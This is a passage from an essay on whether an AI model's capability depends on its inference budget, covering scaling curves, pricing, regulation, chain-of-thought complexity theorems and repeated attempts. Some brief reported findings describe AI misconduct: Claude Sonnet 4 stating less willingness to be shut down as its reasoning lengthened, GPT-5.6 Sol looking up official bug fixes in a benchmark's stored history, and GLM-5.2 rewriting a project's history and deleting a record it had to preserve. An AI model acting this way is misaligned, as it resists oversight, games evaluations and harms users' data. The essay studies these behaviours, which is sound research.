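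The results at different token caps also support Firestone's point. Qwen-3.6-Plus has the best score of the six models at 256,000 tokens and the worst at 2,000. Step-Flash-196B-11B ranks last at the highest cap, with 87.3%, and first at 2,000, with 40.9%. The ranking at the low cap mostly reflects how briefly each model writes.

The method has a bias, because the models didn't know about the lower caps and might have written less if they had. Zeng and colleagues also report that Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 54.4% of the problems when the prompt told it to think for at most 2,048 tokens, and 88.0% with a budget of about 8,000. On AIME, the scores were 10% and 80%. This is a single comparison on one model, but it suggests that a warning doesn't make up for a tight budget. The method also can't detect cases where a model does worse by thinking longer, because lowering the cap can only turn right answers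 into wrong ones.

### What makes a try fair

The mathematics results suggest that a budget is fair if the model stops by itself before reaching it. By that standard, the 8% to 13% of problems that the six models got wrong at 256,000 tokens count as failed attempts.

Agents don't always stop by themselves. In a second experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves on the Tower of Hanoi. In most runs they made no illegal moves but moved the disks back and forth indefinitely, so any cap would have cut them off. For such runs, an evaluator needs a different rule, such as doubling the budget until a doubling brings no new successes. The evaluator may still stop too soon, because AISI found hacking tasks that models solved only with tens of millions of tokens.

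A more basic objection is that the definition has no upper limit, which was also the problem with absolute capabilities. Harding and Sharadin ask for "some set of background conditions", and a thousand years of computation would meet that requirement, so a model today would get credit for everything it might do in that time.

Defenders of the revealing view can reply that success has to be reliable. A model that goes wrong in long attempts doesn't have a capability just because one run in a thousand succeeds. Nor does the program that picks tokens at random, even if someone attaches a proof checker and waits for a valid proof. Its output doesn't depend on the question, so it isn't attempting the task, and the checker does all the useful work. (Repeated attempts by a real model are a harder case, which a later section takes up.) But the reply is weakest for harmful capabilities, where the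 stakes are highest. Harding and Sharadin themselves say that for some of these, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern. If one success is enough to show a capability and compute is unlimited, almost any model counts as capable of almost anything.

The other reply, also available to the resource view, is to count only budgets that somebody could realistically provide. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with their deployment-specific abilities, which depend on the conditions a model will actually meet. Zeng and colleagues list a price of $12 per million output tokens for Gemini-3.1-Pro. At that price, fifty million output tokens cost $600, which easily fits what people normally mean by "can". A model writing 100 tokens a second (an invented but plausible speed) would produce about three trillion tokens in a thousand years, at a cost of about $38 million.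 A government could pay that but couldn't wait that long, so a realistic limit has to cover time as well as money.

Such a limit again makes capability depend partly on prices. Human abilities are vague in a similar way. We say that someone can walk to the next town without settling how many hours she may take, but a rule about releasing a model needs a specific number. Harding and Sharadin suggest in a footnote that the amount of compute needed to bring out an ability through fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. Inference compute could serve the same purpose if evaluators reported each ability together with the smallest amount of inference compute at which it becomes reliable. For the model in the example, they would report that it can do the task and needs about fifty million tokens to do so.

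## The view that capability is a curve over compute

Some researchers think a model's capability depends on its inference budget, much as water's boiling point depends on air pressure. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on top of Mount Everest, where the pressure is lower. On this view, "Can the model do the task?" has no answer until someone specifies a budget. The model in the example can't do its task with one million tokens and can do it with fifty million, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" can.

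AISI takes this position when it calls capability "not a single score but a curve over test-time compute". Written out in full, the idea is a function:

probability of success = f(model, task, budget, protocol)

The protocol here means the rules of the test apart from the budget, such as which tools the model has, how many answers it may submit and what feedback it gets. An evaluator who keeps everything else fixed and varies the budget gets an inference scaling curve.

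The resource view already includes such a function, because B(A), the set of things a system could do with the affordances A, changes with the compute budget. In that view, "capability" refers to particular values of the function, such as its value at today's budget. People who use the word for the whole function, as in the curve view, don't have to decide how much compute counts as "any".

### GPT-5.5 and the single score

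The view's best-known advocate is Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. He described the case that prompted the argument in a June 2026 interview on the podcast No Priors, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*.

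When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported some very small gains over GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% against 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Other gains were larger, such as 82.7% against 75.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Brown recalls that people doubted the new model was much better until they had used it for a few hours. He attributes the small gains to GPT-5.4 reasoning for much longer at its highest setting, which meant the published table compared its long attempts with shorter ones by GPT-5.5. He says GPT-5.5 is substantially better when both models have the same thinking time.

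Brown works for OpenAI, which sells the model, but outside measurements support part of this account. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 on the firm's set of benchmarks and moved OpenAI from a three-way tie for first place to a three-point lead.

An evaluator could instead run every model until its score stops rising and compare the plateaus. Brown says this was reasonable in 2022, when models couldn't reason productively for long. Spending $10 million on inference with GPT-3 would have achieved little more than spending $10, so its curve was nearly flat and one number described it well. Newer models plateau later. *RL for LLMs*, Brown's slides for a Stanford lecture, puts o1's working time at seconds, o3's at minutes, and that of current models with scaffolding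 at days or weeks. Few evaluators can wait weeks for each result, so Brown wants them either to set a budget in tokens, money or time, or to plot the score against one of these.

He also worries about misleading claims of progress. A developer can run an existing model five times, have a judge pick the best answer, and report a higher score for what looks like a better system. The improvement may disappear when the systems are compared at equal compute. Ord raises a similar concern about charts showing that AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks. If spending on each task grows faster than the length of the tasks, part of the apparent progress comes from the spending.

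### Tokens, money or time

Someone who plots capability against compute has to choose how to measure compute, and the choice can change which model looks better. The most direct measure is the number of arithmetic operations, but customers usually can't calculate it because most leading developers don't publish the size of their models.

Tokens are easy to count and work well for comparing one model at different budgets, but less well for comparing different models. GPT-5.5 used 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI charged twice as much for each one, so running the Artificial Analysis benchmarks cost about 20% more (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). GPT-5.5 at its highest setting is therefore to the left of GPT-5.4 on a chart of tokens but to the right of it on a chart of money. Token counts also omit the other resources an agent uses. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had agents try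 to speed up the training of a small language model (METR 2026). In most runs, the experiments the agents launched made up around 70% to 90% of the cost.

A budget measured in money can include all of these expenses, and it puts agents and human workers on the same scale. But prices reflect commercial decisions as well as compute. OpenAI announced that customers who could wait for GPT-5.5's answers would pay half the standard rate, and those who wanted priority would pay 2.5 times that rate. The same weights doing the same work can cost five times as much. On a curve that rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in budget, a fivefold increase adds 14 points.

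List prices are also a poor guide to the final bill. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same list price as its predecessor but used 35% to 40% more tokens, according to The Decoder (2026). *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, describes an "overthinking tax", where a model that is cheap per token becomes expensive because it reasons at length with little benefit. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. The cost of the same query could also vary substantially between runs.

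Prices also fall, so a curve over money needs a date as well as a price list. Brown's slides suggest that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

Time matters most to someone facing a deadline, but it depends on the hardware and on how many copies of the model run at once. OpenAI offers a fast mode for GPT-5.5 that generates tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the cost. A thousand copies running for an hour take the same time as one copy but use far more compute. Brown notes that parallel methods such as best-of-n finish sooner but use compute less efficiently than one long chain of reasoning. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on the Stanford talk, recommends reporting performance against both compute and time.

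A deployer choosing between two models probably wants a curve over money, and a security team that needs to know how quickly an attack could succeed wants one over time. Both curves are informative, but they complicate the view that capability simply *is* the curve, because there are at least three curves, over compute, money and time.

### Two models that change places

Suppose that two invented models, Finch and Heron, take the same test. With C as the budget in dollars per task, their scores follow straight lines on a logarithmic axis:

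Finch: S = 40 + 5 × log₁₀(C)

Heron: S = 10 + 20 × log₁₀(C)

| Budget per task | Finch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | 30% |
| $100 | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 70% |

Finch is ahead at $10, the two are level at $100, and Heron is well ahead at $1,000.

On the resource view, Finch has the greater contextual capabilities where deployers allow $10 a task, and Heron does where they allow $1,000. Raising the cap from $10 to $1,000 adds 10 points to Finch's score and 40 to Heron's, so an auditor has more reason to examine the increase for Heron.

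Someone who thinks compute reveals a capability would call Heron the more capable model and say the $10 test allowed too little compute. That judgement depends on the largest budget the evaluator tries. An evaluator who tested only up to $50 would have picked Finch. And if Heron levelled off at 70% while Finch continued on its current trend, Finch would catch up at $1 million a task.

On the curve view, neither model is more capable in general, because which one is better depends on the budget. A business that can spend $10 on each customer's question should choose Finch. A government concerned about criminals who can spend $1,000 on each attempt should worry more about Heron.

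Such reversals occur. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, every AI agent outperformed the human experts when each had two hours, but the humans beat the best agent when each had eight. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* records a similar switch between two models in a contest to improve the training of a small language model, where lower numbers are better. Claude Sonnet 5 led after 24 hours, with 3,120 to Claude Opus 4.8's 3,180, but Opus 4.8 finished ahead, with 3,018 to Sonnet 5's 3,105. The final figures aren't a fair comparison because Opus 4.8 ran for three days and Sonnet 5 for two, which is another reason to prefer whole curves.

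### Assessing the system or the company

If success depends on the budget and the protocol as well as the weights, the model may be the wrong thing to assess. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it is the wrong thing to regulate, because the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them. They call models a "leaky abstraction" for the risks of advanced AI development.

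Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in the same month that the governor vetoed the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, though it could outperform many leading models in mathematics and coding. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A developer might own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a skilled agent without knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge.

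Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would have to update the rule less often. Regulators also wouldn't have to settle what a model can do before the law applied to its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

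This is a good argument about whom a law should cover, but someone still has to decide what to test and how much compute to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the detailed requirements open. A company-level rule also does little to address what happens after a thief copies the weights and runs them on other machines.

The deployed system, meaning the weights, scaffolding and compute budget as a particular deployer runs them, is a possible unit between the two. Whether the system can do a task then has a definite answer, because the deployer has fixed a point on the curve, but that answer has to be checked again when the deployer raises the budget.

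### The protocol changes the curve

Stating a compute budget isn't enough to establish what a model can do if other test conditions can change the result as much as the budget does. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by 9 points when they weren't.

The curve also depends on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once a model submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so their curve can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

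The curve can also depend on whether the model knows its budget in advance. In a second note, on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that a person who expects to work for a week will start differently from one who expects to work for a day. One long run measured at many points may therefore give a different curve from separate runs in which the model knows each budget from the start. METR doesn't know how large this effect is in practice.

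Defenders can reply that evaluators should simply report the protocol along with the budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. But there are endless possible protocols, and "capability" would become a table that nobody could fill in. A neater solution is to take the best score that any protocol achieves at each budget:

F(budget) = the maximum of f(model, task, budget, protocol) over all protocols

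This gives one curve per model and task, but it also brings back the word "any", which caused trouble for absolute capabilities. Evaluators can test only a few protocols, so the curve they measure is a lower bound on F at every budget, including budgets where the curve looks flat.

### Rules that need one number

A capability threshold means little unless it specifies an inference budget. If a rule restricted models that score 60% or more, it would cover neither Finch nor Heron at $10, and only Heron at $1,000.

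The simplest reply is that a rule can specify a point on the curve. It could restrict models that score 60% with $1,000 per task. Or it could fix the score and limit the cost, restricting any model that reaches 60% for less than $500. That second rule would restrict Heron, which reaches 60% at about $316, but not Finch, which needs $10,000. METR's note describes several ways to reduce a curve to one number, each of which can fail.

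| Single number | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | The score is still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The curve never levels off |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | The model never reaches that score |
| Budget at which humans overtake the agent | The agent is ahead at every budget |

METR tried the last of these on its small-model training task. It estimated that humans became the better value somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the agent.

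Another approach avoids inference budgets by basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses this approach in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is a single number that can be measured without choosing a token cap. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different scaling curves. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

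### A definition or a report?

The curve may be a good way to report a capability without being the capability itself. Even the view's supporters sometimes write as though the two were separate. McFadyen and colleagues say that tests with a fixed budget can "understate frontier capability". If a model's capability at one million tokens is just what it does with one million tokens, an accurate test at that budget can't understate it. Brown likewise suggests in the interview that current models have latent capabilities that nobody has yet found, as though compute reveals what is already there.

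A defender can explain this wording. A score at one million tokens understates the rest of the curve if readers assume the score holds at every budget. "Latent" can mean that nobody has measured the part of the curve where the success occurs.

The other two camps could accept the same curves and still describe them differently. Defenders of the curve view may welcome this, because they can argue that if everyone agrees on the curve, the remaining dispute is over the word "capability" and shouldn't change any decision about releasing a model.

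That would be convincing if evaluators had the whole curve, but they have measured only part of it. Physicists can calculate the boiling point of water at an untested pressure because they understand why pressure matters. Nobody has an equally good theory for language models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they ever used in training, so even a developer's training records may not show where the curve levels off. An evaluator can't predict from a $1,000 test what a model would do with $100,000 without knowing what the extra tokens contribute.

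## Whether longer reasoning adds ability or only time

Extra reasoning tokens might only give a model more time to apply a skill it already has, as extra hours let a slow typist finish a letter. Or they might let the model perform computations it couldn't perform without them. Computer scientists have partly settled this question by proving what a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, can compute with a given number of reasoning tokens.

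### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A network with 100 layers performs 100 steps in sequence for every token it generates, however hard the question is. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because the network starts again from the bottom layer for each new token and can use what it has already written. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the same network can perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence.

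In a shell game with five cups, one ball and a long list of shuffles, it is easy to track the ball by writing down its position after each shuffle, since each step needs only the last position and the next shuffle. Giving the final position at once is much harder, because the effect of the 500th shuffle depends on where the first 499 left the ball.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on essentially this task, which mathematicians call composing permutations of five elements. In most cases, networks that had to answer at once were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five cups. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after every shuffle solved the task with only a few layers. The written steps also gave those networks more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained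 a third group that had to predict the intermediate arrangements but couldn't read them back. That group couldn't solve the task well either.

### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering, where that number is a function of the input length, n.

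| Tokens before the answer | Number when n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most those in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most those in L |
| Linear | About 1,000 | At least all regular languages |
| Polynomial, such as n² | 1 million | Exactly those in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, even if the layers must get wider as the input gets longer. Adding up a column of numbers is one of them. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, roughly a few counters and bookmarks. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine can recognise by reading from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. The shell game fits this description because the machine only has to remember the current arrangement of five cups. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer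 can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of the input's length. This is the usual standard for a problem that computers can handle.

A logarithmic number of reasoning tokens achieves very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it would help, and Li and colleagues proved a stricter limit for networks that store numbers at fixed precision, as real ones do. Such a network stays within AC⁰ with or without those tokens, and circuits in that class can't compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 different sequences, and a wide enough circuit can try all of them at once, so writing the tokens one after another adds nothing. A thousand such tokens can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, which is far too many to try at once.

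Longer reasoning lets a transformer carry out longer computations. Li and colleagues proved that T reasoning tokens are enough for a transformer to simulate any circuit of T simple logic gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and on the next pass the model uses the earlier outputs it needs to compute the next gate. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes.

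These proofs depend on what the tokens contain. Li and colleagues use the proofs to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the reasoning it needed and did no better than when it answered at once. The dots gave the model extra passes but contained no intermediate results for later passes to use.

### What some weights could do

The limits in these theorems hold for every possible set of weights, so no amount of training would let a standard transformer track an arbitrarily long shell game in one pass. (This assumes that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists widely conjecture.) The theorems about gains show only that some set of weights could do the task with enough tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal design such weights by hand, for a slightly idealised transformer, and training may never find them. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi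 tests, for instance, models still failed when the prompt supplied the algorithm.

The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas real inputs are finite. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 shuffles. If each round took a few layers, a network with 100 layers could in principle handle more shuffles than would fit in any context window. The shallow networks in the experiment had too few layers for this. Complexity theorists expect no such shortcut for some other tasks, such as evaluating a deep logic circuit, so the limit matters for much smaller inputs on those tasks.

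At the other extreme, a polynomial number of tokens can be enormous. For an input of one million tokens, n² is a trillion tokens, which would cost $12 million at $12 per million. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably impractical.

So extra tokens can do more than give a model time to finish. For some problems, a transformer can get the answer reliably only by using them. A thousand separate one-pass answers wouldn't replace them, since none could build on another. A defender of the resource view can compare the tokens to scratch paper. Someone who thinks that compute reveals capability can reply that the weights already contained the rule for each step, just as a child who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length on a big enough sheet. Both descriptions fit the theorems. But the next-token function that Harding and Sharadin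 call the model doesn't solve the long shell game alone, because it needs a program, which they count as a background condition, to run it repeatedly on its own output.

### How a model learns to use the time

A model trained only to predict text doesn't necessarily make good use of 50,000 reasoning tokens. Developers teach models to use them mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, the training program adjusts the weights to make the four successful attempts more likely and the other 12 less likely. It then repeats this with many more problems. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If successful attempts more often include checking the arithmetic or returning to an earlier step, those habits become more common. Reasoning also tends to get longer if longer attempts solve more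 of the hard problems.

Developers then need a way to control the length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is penalised during training for attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is trained with a stated effort level and a penalty for every token. More crudely, software interrupts Qwen3's reasoning when it reaches its token limit. Effort settings with the same name can therefore work quite differently.

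The clearest public experiment on forcing a model to reason for more or less time trained the model by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard questions with reasoning and answers written by a Google model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing open-weight model, to imitate the reasoning and answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then controlled how long the model reasoned with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, their program inserted the marker that ends it, so the model had to give its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocked that marker whenever the model was about to produce it and added the word "Wait" instead.

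In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it goes through the letters again and finds three.

The original model solved eight of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (26.7%), the trained model solved 15 (50%), and the trained model with budget forcing solved 17 (56.7%). Training therefore added seven problems and the extra reasoning added two, which is too few to be sure how large its effect is. When the program blocked the marker twice and added "Wait", the model solved one more problem than without the intervention, but adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" instead made no difference.

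The gains levelled off after the program blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model could already reason after pre-training and that their 1,000 examples only activated this ability. Their explanation would support the revealing view, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the examples could also have taught the model new ways to organise a long solution. Either way, the model needed the training before longer reasoning was much use. The original model never matched the trained one, even with repeated attempts and a vote on the answer.

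### Past the budgets used in training

Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would let models keep improving for longer. Tillman considers how long improvement continues the most important difference between two kinds of test-time scaling. In the first, performance improves with compute only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training. If its training included reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens, it does no better with a budget of a million tokens than with 100,000. In the second, which he calls compute extrapolation, performance continues to rise at budgets the model almost never used in training.

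"Almost never" needs a precise meaning, because one enormous training task could set a misleading maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore defines N so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used at most N operations. He counts compute rather than tasks to reflect where most of the learning took place, and adds that 98% or 99.9% would work about as well. A method shows compute extrapolation if it keeps improving performance beyond N.

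He describes the extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, and C is a larger budget, the slope is the number p for which

score at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

As an invented example, let N be equivalent to one million tokens. The model scores 40% there, and its score has been rising by 20 points with each tenfold increase in budget. If that trend continued, it would score 60% at 10 million tokens. If it actually scores 50%, it has made half the expected gain, so p is 0.5. If the score reaches 52% at 20 million tokens and then stops rising, the ceiling is 20 times N. At 100 million tokens the old trend would give 80%, but the model has gained only 12 of the expected 40 points, so p has fallen to 0.3.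 Tillman expects p to fall like this far beyond N, though he thinks many ceilings may be extremely high or may not exist.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained little from compute beyond their training budgets. He believes developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before he wrote in November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects the highest ceilings in fields where partial progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and hacking, because a model can then tell which approaches to pursue. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, since developers don't publish how much compute each training task used. If a model's performance keeps rising up to 50 million tokens, it may be extrapolating remarkably well, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that size.

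The examples in published experiments are modest. *UniT* (2026) describes a model that draws a picture, inspects it and edits it over several rounds. The model trained on sequences averaging 3.6 rounds and could use sequences averaging 4.7. The increase is about a third, and some training sequences were probably longer than average, so the result may not count as compute extrapolation under the 99% definition.

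If Tillman is right, the distinction affects how much compute "any" budget should include. If a model gains nothing beyond N, the developer can stop testing at N. Compute extrapolation removes that stopping point. It also weakens the idea that a model only repeats at greater length what it practised. A model that improves at 20 times N is handling attempts of a length it rarely saw in training, so it must have learned something general about how to continue.

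### When more reasoning makes answers worse

If longer reasoning only gave a model more time, it should rarely do harm, since a model that had found the answer could stop. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, the model is told about an apple and an orange, and that a friend gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. It is then asked how many fruits there are. The answer is two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all such questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. In the transcripts, the model often came close to the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant probability.

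They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the models to reason more or less. In the natural version, they asked each question five times without mentioning length and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. In the natural version, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit-counting questions with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but there was no such fall in the controlled version.

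The natural results are weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more. When Muennighoff and colleagues generated answers repeatedly until one fitted a length limit, the answers that fitted a tight limit were more often right. They suspect that in those cases the model had taken a correct approach from the start. Gema and colleagues found that o3-mini did better on logic puzzles when they asked for more reasoning, even though its naturally longer answers were worse. The controlled decline in Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that length causes errors. Claude Opus 4 also declined when the distraction was computer code, although OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on that version.

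These results don't show that inverse scaling is the normal case. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to elicit failures, and they saw no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. When models had to predict grades from data with misleading features, a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the errors.

Longer reasoning can also change what a model is inclined to do. Gema and colleagues report that the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressing willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased. Most models in their safety tests were stable, but a test with short reasoning could have missed this change.

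Newer models show declines too, though many are small. Sun and colleagues compared effort settings on eight models and four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. It failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. They ran each task only once at each setting, and if each of these 13 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. In repeated runs on another benchmark, they found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The eight lost tasks are therefore poor evidence that higher effort took away an ability.

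Sun and colleagues have better evidence that higher effort changes how a model does a task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software's stored history sometimes contained the official fix for the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. An evaluator who saw only the original scores would have credited longer reasoning with some gains that came from finding the official fix.

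Higher effort also led the agents to check their work more, which didn't always help. GLM-5.2 passed a software repository cleanup task at lower effort. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it had to preserve.

On two other recent benchmarks, more reasoning effort raised some models' scores and lowered others'. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compares low and high effort on 200 questions. A Sol model's score rose from 59.5% to 74%, while a Gemini model's fell from 15.5% to 8%. The Sol model's score also fell on one type of apparatus, from 70% to 50%, but there were only ten questions of that type, so the difference is two answers. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business data. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the last step, from high to extra-high, added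 between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Some other models' scores dropped, but by less than two points and within the margin of error. One reason may be that long reasoning fills the context window. Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models, accounted for all 65 runs that ran out of room.

For the strongest current models, more reasoning usually helps, though there are exceptions. Most of these experiments, however, changed an instruction or a setting and not just a limit. A higher cap leaves a model free to stop early, whereas a higher effort setting changes how it works, even on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort. A lower score at higher effort therefore doesn't show that a larger budget reduced what the model could do.

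### The slope to the model, the point to the deployer

A possible compromise between the three views is to treat the slope of the scaling curve as a property of the model and the point on the curve as the deployer's choice. In the invented example of Finch and Heron, each tenfold increase in budget added 5 points to Finch's score and 20 to Heron's. Those rates would be properties of the models, while whoever runs them would choose whether to spend $10 or $1,000 per task.

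Much of the evidence favours this proposal. Training determines whether a model can use long reasoning at all, and AISI finds that newer models make better use of large budgets. A deployer can't give Finch the same slope as Heron by paying for more compute. The proposal also explains why extra compute looks like a resource in one setting and like part of the model in another, since the same increase in budget achieves little with one model and a great deal with the other.

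But the slope depends on how the reasoning length is controlled, not only on the weights. Muennighoff and colleagues measured it for one model on the same 30 AIME problems. With budget forcing, accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer. When they stated a token limit in the prompt, the average slope was negative, partly because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably. Enforcing the stated limits with budget forcing made the slope positive again. The deployer usually chooses the method of control, and so affects the slope as well as the point.

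The slope also depends on the task, as the *CaveBench* results for Sol suggest, and on the range of budgets. A model without compute extrapolation has a positive slope below N and a slope of zero above it. Performance depends on both the slope and where a model's line starts. Finch is ahead at $10 despite its lower slope because its line starts higher, which is also a result of training.

A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses tokens more efficiently. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, separates the two by testing a family of DeepSeek models of different sizes on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got bigger, but more slowly for larger models. The number of tokens needed grew as a power of the problem's size, in a way that didn't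 vary systematically with the size of the model. In symbols, for a problem of size n:

chance of success ≈ e^(−n/s)

tokens needed ≈ c × n^k

Larger models had a larger s, but not a consistently smaller c or k. Two hypothetical models with s = 10 and s = 20 and the same c and k would need about the same number of tokens for a problem of size 10. Both would fail below that budget, and above it they would succeed about 37% and 61% of the time, respectively. The second model uses no fewer tokens, but its success rate rises more steeply over the same range of budgets because it makes fewer mistakes along the way.

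The proposal works better if it assigns the model a whole curve of performance against inference compute for each task, under a stated protocol, and leaves the deployer responsible for both the protocol and the compute budget. Raising a token cap then moves the system along the curve. Rewriting the prompt, changing the effort setting or finding a better way to manage long contexts may move it to a different curve, in which case the old test results no longer show what the system can do.

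## Whether success by repeated attempts counts

A model that solves a task in one attempt out of fifty is unreliable at that task, but a few hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. Parallel scaling uses extra compute to make these repeated attempts. No single attempt gets better, so it is less clear than with longer reasoning that the added successes are evidence of what the model can do.

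### Coverage for one task and for many

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and coverage is the average of pass@k over a set of tasks.

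The average success rate on single attempts doesn't determine coverage, the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt. A benchmark on which every task has p = 0.02 has the same average as one on which half the tasks have p = 0.04 and the other half are impossible for the model. As the number of independent attempts grows, coverage approaches 100% on the first benchmark but only 50% on the second.

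| Attempts per task | Every task at p = 0.02 | Half at 0.04, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

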